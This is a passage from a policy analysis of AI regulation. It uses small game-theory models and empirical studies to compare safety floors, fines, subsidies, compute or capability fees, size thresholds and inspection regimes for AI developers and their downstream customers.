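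The next table applies these results to a hypothetical market with a target of 10, of which the supplier covers 6.

| Measure | Supplier contributes | Each customer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Floor of 9 on the product | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Floor of 12 on the product | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Floor of 8 on the supplier | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Floor of 12 on the supplier | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Accident fines that raise the target to 11 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
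| Subsidy to customers that raises the target to 11 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Subsidy that raises the supplier's contribution to 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

A moderate floor on the supplier doesn't make the product safer, because the customers cut their own work by the same amount. It can still be worthwhile, since the supplier does the work once and every customer benefits. But a regulator that wants safer products has to set the supplier's floor above the level the customers would have reached anyway. A law that regulates only the model maker may therefore fail to make products safer if its floor is too low. In the two-firm game, by contrast, even a slightly higher floor on the maker made the product safer.

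Competition among the customers pushes each of them to do more safety work, but every new competitor also reduces everybody's margins and lowers the target. The supplier gains more from its safety work when it has more customers to charge. Total safety may therefore fall as the first few competitors enter the market and rise once there are many. With enough customers, the supplier may do all of the safety work. It also invests more in safety when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay by the token.

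### Who pays for fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents increase safety whether the customers (the companies that build on the AI model) add safety work of their own or the supplier (the model maker) does it all. A subsidy, however, has to go to the right party. While the customers are still adding safety work, paying the supplier to do more just lets the customers do less. Once the supplier does all the safety work, a small subsidy to the customers has no useful effect, but one to the supplier makes the product safer.

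In the main version of the model, customers alone bear the cost of accidents, so any fine reaches them first. They pass part of it back to the supplier when they negotiate the access fee, because the fee depends on how much they gain from access. Suppose the supplier has enough bargaining power to get 40% of that gain. If fines and extra safety work reduce a customer's gain by 10, its access fee falls by about 4, leaving the customer with a loss of about 6. The supplier bears the rest, even though the regulator never charged it. Tsoy also considers a supplier that is itself liable for accidents and finds similar results.

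Fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise profits, but someone else has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of the cost of a supplier subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. Such a subsidy could also solve a bargaining problem. The supplier's customers may be willing, as a group, to pay for extra safety work that helps them all, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the payment never happens.

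### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to a more detailed treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A difference in how downstream firms respond to a maker's cutbacks probably matters a lot. In the two-firm game, the downstream firm normally adds 0.5 however little the maker has done, so a maker that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The floor changes this by forcing the downstream firm to fill the gap. Tsoy's customers fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak floor gives the supplier no new reason to cut back.

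The maker's incentive to work on safety also depends on when its payment is agreed. Tsoy's supplier negotiates its fee after it has done its safety work, so it receives part of whatever that work saves its customers. In the other paper, the maker agrees on its share beforehand and earns nothing from doing more safety work once the downstream firm is working only to meet the floor. Neither paper measures whether businesses pay more for a safer model, or how much safety work they do themselves when a model falls short, and a regulator choosing between the two accounts would want to know both.

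Competition between model makers could also reduce backfiring. Laufer and colleagues suggest that downstream firms might choose a maker that has already invested enough in safety. Their model includes only one maker, as does Tsoy's main model. That is a serious omission because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, although a company that has built its product around one of them may find it hard to switch.

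### Where the assumptions matter most

Both models assume that the regulator enforces its floors perfectly. Weaker enforcement could reduce the backfiring or make it worse. In the first example, suppose the downstream firm meets the 0.9 floor half the time and otherwise adds its usual 0.5. The maker's best choice is then 0.25, and the product averages about 0.83, worse than the 0.9 under perfect enforcement. If the downstream firm complied less than 40% of the time, the maker could no longer rely on it and would go back to 0.5. A regulator would find it hard to predict which would happen.

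Treating safety as a single quantity is a bigger problem, because it implies that a downstream firm can replace any work the maker leaves undone. Laufer's own example of the medical software company suggests otherwise, since that company can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model. A product that reached 0.9 through downstream work alone might therefore be more dangerous than one that reached 0.9 through work at both stages. Downstream work can also undo the maker's work. The June 2025 revision notes research in which adapting a model for better performance weakened its safeguards, but the formal model doesn't allow for this. Tsoy allows the supplier's safety data to be less useful than the customers' own, but still adds the two together.

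These problems are a reason to give each company duties that match what it can fix. The EU's AI Act already sets separate requirements for model makers and for companies that build applications. Whether this approach backfires depends on how demanding each set of requirements turns out to be, and the law has no single safety scale for comparing them.

Revenue also rises with safety in both models, directly in Laufer and colleagues' and through lower accident costs in Tsoy's. This assumption is reasonable for faults that customers notice, such as a medical summary that leaves out an allergy, but much less so for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. If customers paid nothing extra for protection against such a risk, the maker might already be doing very little about it, in which case a weak downstream rule could displace almost no voluntary effort.

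## Basing a fee on size or capability

Once a regulator has decided which companies should pay a fee, it has to choose what the amount depends on. New York and Illinois have left this open. A regulator could charge every developer the same fee, or base the fee on the developer's turnover, its computing power or the capability of its models. It could also reduce the fee for developers that prove they have done more safety work.

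The choice between size and capability matters more as the fee gets larger. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that US appropriations for 2026 gave up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre. If five developers split that cost equally, each would owe $2 million, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. A company of that size would hardly change its plans over such a fee, however the regulator calculated it. Other proposals involve much more money, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund.

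### What each kind of fee encourages

A flat fee normally doesn't change a developer's capability or safety effort, but it can keep new companies out of the market. A $2 million fee would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales.

If the fee were 0.02% of turnover instead, the start-up would owe only $2,000. A turnover fee is much easier on new companies, although they owe it even while they are losing money. It also takes a share of the extra sales a developer wins by making its models safer or more capable, which slightly weakens the incentive to do either. A tax on profit avoids both problems in principle, because a company can deduct what it spends on safety, but Faivre and Cen point out that companies may move their reported profits to places with lower taxes.

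Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a charge on usage, which is close to a turnover fee. Their token tax would add a percentage to the bill for the text that a model processes, and the cloud company that runs the model would check the amounts. Irwin and colleagues rate this tax as less of a risk to innovation than a tax on computing operations, but the rating is their own judgement. A token tax doesn't apply to training, so a developer could build a far more capable model and owe nothing until it sold access. The proposal would also exempt sales from one business to another, which would leave out many of the ways companies use AI.

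A fee on computing power or capability gives developers a direct reason to build less powerful models. A start-up with small models would pay little, but one that wanted to compete with the leading developers would owe the fee from its first large training run, perhaps years before it had much revenue. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a rough guide to how capable a model is, since better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. A fee based on capability tests would give developers a reason to make their models score badly on them.

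A fee reduced for proven safety is the only one of the four that directly rewards safety effort. Its effect on new companies depends on how much the proof costs. A small developer might do careful work but be unable to afford the evaluations needed to earn the reduction.

### Does a fee on capability reduce safety effort?

It depends on whether capability and safety help or hinder each other. A small made-up model shows why. A developer chooses its capability a and its safety effort s to maximise

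profit = a − a²/2 + 0.6s − s²/2 + k·a·s − f·a

where f is the fee for each unit of capability. Both kinds of work bring in money, but each further unit costs more than the last. The number k describes how the two interact. It is positive if each makes the other more valuable, as when hospitals will buy a powerful diagnostic tool only if it is also reliable. It is negative if they get in each other's way, as when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses useful ones.

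The developer's best choices satisfy two conditions:

a = 1 − f + k·s

s = 0.6 + k·a

The fee appears only in the first condition, so it can change safety effort only by changing capability. If k is 0, safety effort stays at 0.6 whatever the fee is.

Suppose k is 0.5 and the fee rises from 0 to 0.2. Capability falls from 1.73 to 1.47. Safety work is worth less on a weaker model, so safety effort falls too, from 1.47 to 1.33. If k is −0.5, the same fee raises safety effort from 0.13 to 0.27, because the developer gives up some capability that was hindering safety.

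The table compares this fee with others in the same model.

| Charge | Capability (k = 0.5) | Safety effort (k = 0.5) | Capability (k = −0.5) | Safety effort (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a flat fee the developer can afford | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 10% of turnover | 1.43 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 per unit of capability | 1.47 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 per unit of all computing power | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
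| 0.2 per unit of capability, minus 0.2 per unit of safety effort | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A capability fee can reduce risk even if it also reduces safety effort. When k is 0.5, the fee lowers safety effort but shrinks the gap between capability and safety effort from 0.27 to 0.13. If harm depends on the size of that gap, the public is better off. This assumes that a unit of capability adds as much danger as a unit of safety effort removes. If it adds less than half as much, the fee increases risk.

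The turnover fee raises about the same amount as the capability fee when k is 0.5 (0.30 and 0.29), but it reduces safety effort more because, in the table, everything the developer gains from safety counts as sales, and the fee takes a tenth of sales. If the gain came from avoiding lawsuits instead, a turnover fee would reduce safety effort less.

If each unit of safety effort uses as much computing as a unit of capability, the fee on all computing power reduces safety effort whether k is positive or negative, and it leaves the gap between capability and safety unchanged. The regulator could exempt computing used for safety, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. Faivre and Cen expect a similar problem with any tax on AI activities, because companies would relabel as many of them as possible.

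All of these numbers are illustrative. A real developer's k is unknown, and it probably differs between kinds of safety work. For example, making a model more reliable may help sales, while work to stop it from helping with weapons may bring in no revenue and annoy some legitimate customers.

### What a rebate for safety costs

In the last row of the table, the developer pays 0.2 for each unit of capability and gets 0.2 back for each unit of safety effort. When k is 0.5, safety effort rises to 1.60, which is higher than with no charge. But the fee and the rebate are then both 0.32, so the regulator collects nothing.

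A smaller rebate can keep safety effort from falling and still leave some revenue. With k at 0.5, a rebate of 0.1 per unit brings safety effort back to 1.47, its level before the fee. The developer still pays 0.16 overall, and its capability is 1.53 instead of 1.73. In this model, a rebate of k·f per unit always cancels the fee's effect on safety effort. If k is negative, safety effort does not fall even without a rebate, although a rebate would still increase it.

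The regulator can't observe s directly, so it has to pay for something it can check. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on standard tests (benchmarks) of safety, fairness or privacy. They warn that companies may pass the tests without changing the underlying risk much, unless the regulator chooses the tests carefully and keeps updating them.

Rewarding spending instead of results would avoid the benchmark problem, but developers would have little reason to spend the money well. Small differences in the rule can matter too. Faivre and Cen consider a tax credit for AI companies that pay the creators of their training data. A credit based on the total amount paid encourages a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid encourages many small payments. A safety rebate would have the same problem. If it rewarded the number of tests,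 a developer might run many quick ones and skip a long investigation that would have found more.

### Making computing power more expensive

A fee on computing power raises its price for developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study price changes of this kind in a formal model. Developers compete for a prize of fixed size and divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster costs everyone. Performance and safety follow

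performance = B·Xₚ^β

safety = A·Xₛ^α·performance^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power spent on performance and safety, A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with computing. The last number, θ (theta), describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety here is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 9 means a 90% chance that the developer doesn't cause one.

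For identical developers, a higher price of computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a price rise leads a developer to cut both uses of computing to a quarter. Its performance halves. The cut in safety computing also halves its safety, but a weaker model is easier to make safe, and this can offset the loss:

- If θ is 2, the weaker model is four times easier to make safe. Safety therefore doubles from 9 to 18, and the chance of a disaster falls from 10% to about 5%.
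- If θ is 1, the two effects cancel out.
- If θ is 0.5, safety falls to about 6.4, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 14%.

This agrees with the worked example, in which a charge on all computing power harmed safety more than a charge on capability alone. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a fee improves safety only if capability makes safety hard enough to achieve that reducing capability makes up for the safety computing developers can no longer afford.

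Jensen and colleagues also look at different prices for different developers. They study discounts, not surcharges, but a surcharge on the leading developer gives its rivals the same kind of relative advantage as a discount. Where safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the less productive developer can be harmful, because a closer race leads both developers to put less effort into safety. It is then better to help the more productive one, or neither. Where safety and performance barely conflict, and every developer can cause a disaster, not just the winner, helping the less productive developer may be better, since both are willing to invest in safety anyway. So a surcharge on the most capable developer slows that developer down but may also make the race closer, and these two effects may conflict.

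A large enough fee discount for one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because rivals can no longer compete and that developer can concentrate on safety. This wouldn't be strictly true if the winner also gained from better performance for its own sake. The discount would also create a near-monopoly. A small discount can instead reduce safety.

Rewarding a developer for its cautious reputation can also backfire. If one developer believes that safety is somewhat harder to achieve than its rival does, giving the cautious developer a discount may lead the rival to put less effort into safety to keep up. Helping the cautious developer is reliably better only if the two disagree very strongly and only the winner can cause a disaster. These discounts are unconditional. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research could study discounts for developers that commit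 to a certain level of safety, which would be much closer to a safety rebate.

These results come from computer calculations for a range of chosen values, not mathematical proofs. The model doesn't let developers enter or leave the market, so it can't show whether a higher price would keep new companies out. There is much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

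### Stricter rules for established companies

Size-based fees and rules apply mainly to established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how stricter safety demands on an established company affect a newcomer. Each company decides how much of its training data to label with the answers that are best for performance and how much with the safest answers. The established company must be safer because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Users then choose whichever company's model performs better.

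Safety and performance partly conflict in this model, so the established company gives up some performance to meet its stricter standard. A newcomer with no safety standard can therefore match its performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has unlimited data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also use a rate of improvement estimated for language models to calculate how much data the newcomer needs when the established company's data are limited. At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company. Once the established company is larger, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly, so a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises it only about 8-fold. Eventually, the requirement stops growing even if the established company adds more data.

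The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer has to meet a standard similar to the established company's. If the established company has unlimited data and the newcomer's standard is only a little looser, the newcomer needs nearly 8 times as much data each time the performance advantage from the looser standard halves. Once that advantage is small, each further halving means it needs about 15 times as much.

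Stricter rules for large companies may therefore increase competition while moving users to less safe products. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this a race to the bottom for safety. In their model, the newcomer wins customers by being less safe, while the established company maintains its safety because it has to meet its standard.

A regulator could avoid some of this by exempting small companies from fees but not from basic safety rules. In the model, entry would still be harder than if newcomers were exempt from the rules as well. The model assumes that users look only at performance, and it doesn't show whether the newcomer would survive for long. The newcomer's advantage is smaller when safety and performance are more closely linked, as they might be in products whose buyers care about reliability.

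### Staying below a size threshold

Companies may also limit their growth to avoid a rule or a fee. Good evidence of this comes from France, where labour law becomes much stricter for companies with 50 or more employees. They must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about their staff.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies from 1995 to 2007, when some rules applied only to companies with 50 or more employees. Many companies had just under 50 employees, and the number dropped sharply at exactly 50. US companies show no such pattern. By comparing the actual distribution of company sizes with the one expected without the rules, the paper estimated that the rules cost companies above the threshold about as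 much as a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the overall loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on the paper's economic model, which counts the rules' costs but not any benefits.

Small companies were the main winners and workers lost the most, according to the same estimates. The rules reduced larger companies' demand for workers, which pushed wages down, and small companies could hire at those lower wages while being exempt from the rules. A fee on large AI developers could likewise cost their customers or staff money and benefit smaller rivals.

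*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines the same threshold and finds that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their exports grew, companies just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than others. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%. Most of the loss came from companies that had grown large enough to face the rules and then innovated less, not from companies that stayed small.

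The reduction was limited to incremental patents. A company that was going to cross the threshold anyway aimed for a large innovation, because a small one would leave it just above the line, with all of the new costs and little extra income. If AI developers reacted in the same way to a computing threshold, they might skip a modest step above it and make a much larger one. This would be worrying if big jumps in capability are harder to test and prepare for than small ones. The analogy is limited, though, because hiring a fiftieth employee is very different from training a larger model.

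How a regulator calculates the fee also affects how many companies limit their growth to avoid it. Suppose a developer with revenue of $500 million or more owes 2% of its entire revenue, and it keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit. At $499 million it owes nothing, but at $500 million it owes $10 million. It would have to grow to about $556 million before it earned more, after the fee, than it did just below the threshold. If the 2% applied only to revenue above $500 million, the developer would keep 18 of the 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar and would have no reason to stay below the threshold.

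Even a badly written revenue threshold would give the biggest developers little reason to limit their revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would have to give up more than 95% of it to get below $500 million. The incentive is strongest for companies close to the threshold, which can delay sales or license a model to another company. Splitting up a company wouldn't help in New York or Illinois, because their laws count the revenue of affiliates.

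A computing threshold is probably easier to avoid, because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer can plan a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ and lose very little performance. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds of this kind "brittle" and expect companies to restructure around them. They also note that some methods, such as elaborate prompting, can adapt a model without further training. AI developers may already be keeping training runs just below the thresholds, but too few developers are near them to produce a pattern as clear as the French one.

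### Whether capable developers should pay more

The main argument for charging capable developers more is that their models can do more harm. Faivre and Cen note that some of the greatest risks come from large models, whose useful abilities can also serve dangerous purposes, and that a few companies receive most of the profit. Those companies can usually afford to pay, and they create much of the need for oversight. Tobacco companies in the United States already pay fees that help fund the agency that regulates them.

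However, a charge on capability alone is a crude response to that harm, because two developers with equally capable models pay the same even if one is much more careful. Developers may also see the fee as permission to take the risk, a concern Faivre and Cen raise about taxes on harmful activities in general. A fee high enough to change behaviour may also make developers move their training to another country.

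A developer's potential to cause harm also doesn't always match its ability to pay. A start-up with almost no revenue could train a dangerous model, while a very profitable company might sell only modest ones. Faivre and Cen discuss taxes on unusually high profits, which would reach the companies that gain most from AI without requiring a definition of a large model. But such a tax doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous ways of earning profits, so it is better suited to raising revenue than to reducing harm.

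A regulator could base each company's fee on revenue or profit, and use capability to decide which safety rules the company has to follow. If the regulator also wanted to discourage dangerous capability, it could add a fee on capability with a rebate for safety work, provided it could reliably measure that work. A regulator that only needs to cover its own costs has little reason to charge for capability.

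## Setting the size and likelihood of a penalty

Lawmakers can raise the expected penalty for a breach by making the penalty larger or more likely. Making it more likely usually costs the public much more, because that takes inspectors, tests and lawyers.

The standard account of this choice comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In this account, a person breaks a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of the same time and money. A higher fine and a higher chance of conviction both make breaking the rule less attractive.

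### What would outweigh a delay

Suppose a developer with revenue running at $65 billion a year would lose 2% of it, or $1.3 billion, by holding back a model for more safety work. A fine of 3% of revenue, the EU's limit, would be $1.95 billion. If the company cares only about the average outcome, this fine deters it from skipping the work only if the chance of being fined is above two thirds (1.3/1.95). A $1 million fine, the most the state laws allow for a first violation, can't deter it alone even if the fine is certain, because it would take 1,300 such fines to match the loss from the delay.

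The revenue figure is close to one that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026, citing a single source. The Reuters figure is an unaudited run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. The 2% is an assumption that would fit a ten-week delay in which sales are about 10% lower than they otherwise would be. The loss would be smaller than the lost revenue, because the company also saves the cost of serving those customers. If half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delay costs $650 million and the break-even chance falls to one third.

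Fast growth weakens the fine further. The EU's limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so a company that took in $20 billion that year would owe at most $600 million, even if its revenue has grown since. Even if the company were sure to be fined that much, the fine would be less than the $1.3 billion cost of a delay.

### Rare, huge fines or frequent, smaller ones

A 50% chance of a $2.6 billion fine, a 10% chance of $13 billion and a 1% chance of $130 billion all deter a company equally if it cares only about its expected loss, which is $1.3 billion in each case. Becker noted that a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money, while catching more offenders takes police and courts. If only the expected fine mattered, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

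Estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders usually respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. In Becker's theory, this means that offenders like risk, and a finite punishment with a reasonable chance of conviction then works better than an extreme punishment with a tiny chance. Judges and juries may also be reluctant to convict when the punishment is very severe. The crimes studied included burglary and robbery, so the finding may not apply to company boards.

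Mistaken sanctions are another reason to avoid rare, huge fines. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution, such as a lender, that checks applicants who may fake their qualifications. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. But the checks sometimes flag an honest applicant, who suffers more if the penalty is severe. An institution that counts this harm therefore prefers milder penalties and more checks than one that ignores it. The same argument applies to AI laws, perhaps more strongly while the rules are new and regulators may misjudge what a developer promised in a vaguely worded framework.

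### When the inspector reacts to the fine

Becker's calculation treats the chance of detection as a fixed number. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected to this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He compared somebody without an umbrella, who is deciding whether to stay at home, with a driver who is deciding whether to speed. The driver's decision is different because the police, unlike the rain, respond to people's plans.

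Suppose a developer saves 4 by skipping required safety work, but pays a fine of 10 if it skips the work and the regulator then inspects it. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a violation is worth 5 to it. The developer and the regulator choose at the same time, and neither can commit to a choice in advance.

If the developer always complied, the regulator would save money by not inspecting. The developer would then start skipping the work, the regulator would go back to inspecting, and the developer would comply again. In the only equilibrium, each side mixes its choices so that the other gains nothing by switching:

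inspection rate = g/F

violation rate = c/b

where g is what the developer saves by violating the rule, F the fine, c the cost of an inspection and b the value to the regulator of catching a violation. Here the regulator inspects 40% of the time and the developer violates the rule 20% of the time. The fine appears only in the first equation, so a larger fine reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged.

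| Change to the example | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| Fine doubled to 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Inspection cost halved to 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Catching a violation worth 10 to the regulator | 40% | 10% |
| Inspecting a compliant developer costs the regulator an extra 1 | 40% | 33% |

A later article by Tsebelis states this conclusion in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached it again in two other models, one where both sides lack information about each other and one where they have more options.

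In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model of AI training. One AI system answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. At equilibrium, a larger penalty for bad answers makes checking less frequent but doesn't change the share of good answers. They point out that the two systems won't generally settle at this equilibrium. If regulators and developers behaved similarly, periods of lax enforcement might alternate with crackdowns.

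The result depends on the regulator placing the same value on catching a violation, whatever the fine. If the regulator keeps the money, a larger fine gives it more reason to inspect. In the example, a regulator that cared only about fine revenue would accept a 10% violation rate with a fine of 10 and a 5% rate with a fine of 20. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a revision of the game that draws on British research, also concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

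How much a regulator gains from catching a violation depends partly on how the government judges the regulator's work. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission's checks on fur and textile labels. In the 1966 financial year, the agency inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, at a cost of about $1.27 million plus overhead. Stigler complained that it reported such totals without any standard for how much enforcement was enough. An AI regulator that had to justify its budget by the number of cases would have little reason to keep inspecting once developers complied.

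### Inspections fixed by law

A legislature can make the size of the fine matter again by fixing the inspection rate, which prevents the regulator from cutting back. Suppose the law in the example requires a 25% chance of inspection. With a fine of 10, skipping the work costs the developer 2.5 on average and saves it 4, so it violates the rule. With a fine of 20, skipping the work costs 5 on average, so the developer complies.

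*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general version for people who claim benefits or credit from an authority. If the authority chooses its audit rates well and commits to them in advance, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority and society as a whole, even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the authority.

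Keeping to planned inspections is difficult when everyone complies, because the inspections find nothing and look like a waste of money. Illinois's yearly audit avoids some of this problem because the law sets the schedule and developers hire the auditors. But the Attorney General still decides whether to sue. If the auditor has a 60% chance of finding a breach and the state then has a 50% chance of suing and winning, the chance of a sanction is 30%. That is well below the two thirds in the $65 billion example, even though the audit is certain to happen.

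### When higher fines add little

Fines can improve compliance a lot at first and then add less and less. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found this in a model of companies that must delete personal data on request. Deleting the stored records isn't enough, because an AI model trained on them still reflects them. The company can adjust the AI model to reduce the records' influence, a process called machine unlearning, but this makes it less accurate.

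The company chooses how much influence to leave, which the model measures by ε (epsilon). At 0, the data have no influence left. At 0.6, unlearning may produce a given result up to about 1.8 times as often as training without the data would have. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and each costs 1. A company that fails any test pays a fine and must then reduce ε to at least 0.1. If the auditor runs m tests, the chance of detection is

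1 − e^(−m·ε)

so the auditor is more likely to catch a company that has left more influence. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

The table shows solutions to Lin and colleagues' equilibrium equation for a company that must remove 5% of its training data. The other values come from their simulations. Fractional numbers of tests are averages.

| Fine | Influence left (ε) | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
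|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |

Doubling the fine from 1 to 2 lowers ε by 0.50, but doubling it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 0.06. Lin and colleagues call this penalty saturation, and in their simulations the improvement levels off once the fine passes about 2. Higher fines still lower ε, but by less, because each further step of unlearning reduces accuracy more. Lowering ε from 1.10 to 0.60 reduces the company's model performance by about 3.7 units, while the much smaller step from 0.20 to 0.14 reduces it by about 10.8.

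Because the auditor in this model counts fines as revenue, it runs more tests as the fine rises, whereas in Tsebelis's game a higher fine leads to fewer inspections.

Lin and colleagues also compared secret inspection plans with announced ones. Announcing the plan always improves the auditor's overall result, which combines compliance with fine revenue minus costs. But an auditor that cares mostly about money would announce fewer tests, and the company would do less unlearning. Announcing inspections in advance therefore helps the public only if whoever sets the inspection rate cares enough about compliance.

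The numbers don't transfer to large developers, because Lin and colleagues calibrated the model on a small program for recognising handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. A fine of 2 means twice the cost of one test. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, since many kinds of safety work probably also become more expensive as a developer does more of them.

### When a company cannot pay

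A company can't lose more than it owns, so raising a penalty or damages award above that amount adds no deterrence. Steven Shavell and other legal scholars call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay everything it owes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, applies the idea to AI developers and notes that even large companies can be judgment-proof if the accident is big enough.

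Suppose an AI accident would cause $100 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening this year. Safety work costing $30 million would halve that chance, saving the public $500 million on average. A developer with assets of $2 billion would save itself only $10 million on average, so it would not do the work. Making it liable for ten times the harm would change nothing, because it would still lose at most $2 billion.

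A small effect works in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts the company, any money it saved by neglecting safety goes to the victims anyway, so safety work costs the company slightly less than it appears to. Trout explains that this matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the effect would be worth less than $1 million.

Even a developer with a very high market value might be unable to pay the state and the victims after a catastrophe, because much of that value is likely to come from expected future business, which could disappear. The developer might also expect the government to rescue it, which would weaken the deterrent further.

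### Penalties that rise with the breach

A penalty should also discourage a company that has decided to break a rule from breaking it more seriously. Stigler calls this marginal deterrence. He writes that if the state cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000.

Suppose a developer can save 1 by filing a report late or 8 by skipping a dangerous-capability test, and has a 30% chance of being fined for either. A flat fine of 20 would cost it 6 on average, which is more than enough to deter the late report but too little to deter skipping the test. A fine of 5 for the late report and 40 for the skipped test would cost 1.5 and 12 on average, enough to deter both.

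A low maximum fine can cause the same problem even in a law that tells courts to consider severity. If a moderately serious breach draws the maximum, a much worse one draws the same fine. A limit on the total fine for several breaches would have a similar effect, because a developer that had reached it would face no further fine for another breach.

Stigler also points out that repeated offences are easier to catch. If each breach has a 10% chance of detection, somebody who commits ten has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. This favours one large breach over many small ones, unless the penalty and the regulator's attention both increase with the size of the breach. A developer could respond by doing all the routine paperwork and taking only the shortcut that saves the most, such as ending a long safety evaluation early.

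### When people treat a fine as a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (just under $3) for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres almost doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

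Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty and started to treat the extra time as a service they were buying. Or they may have learned from the fine that the centre wouldn't do anything worse. The second explanation doesn't require any change in parents' morals. If it is correct, a credible threat of a harsher penalty might have restored their punctuality.

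The study covered only ten centres in one city and tested one very small fine, so it doesn't show that large fines fail. Parents collecting children also differ from companies that already employ lawyers to estimate the cost of a breach. Still, something similar could happen inside an AI developer. Staff who argue for a delay because the company promised one may find it harder to persuade their managers once everyone knows that breaking the promise costs at most $1 million.

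### What inspections and fines have done elsewhere

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study can't separate the effect of fines from the effect of inspectors pointing out hazards, but it measured injuries and not just compliance.

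Fines can also influence companies that don't receive them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by pulp and paper mills in the United States. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation for willingness to fine. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The first fine against an AI developer might likewise matter more for what other developers learn from it than for its amount.

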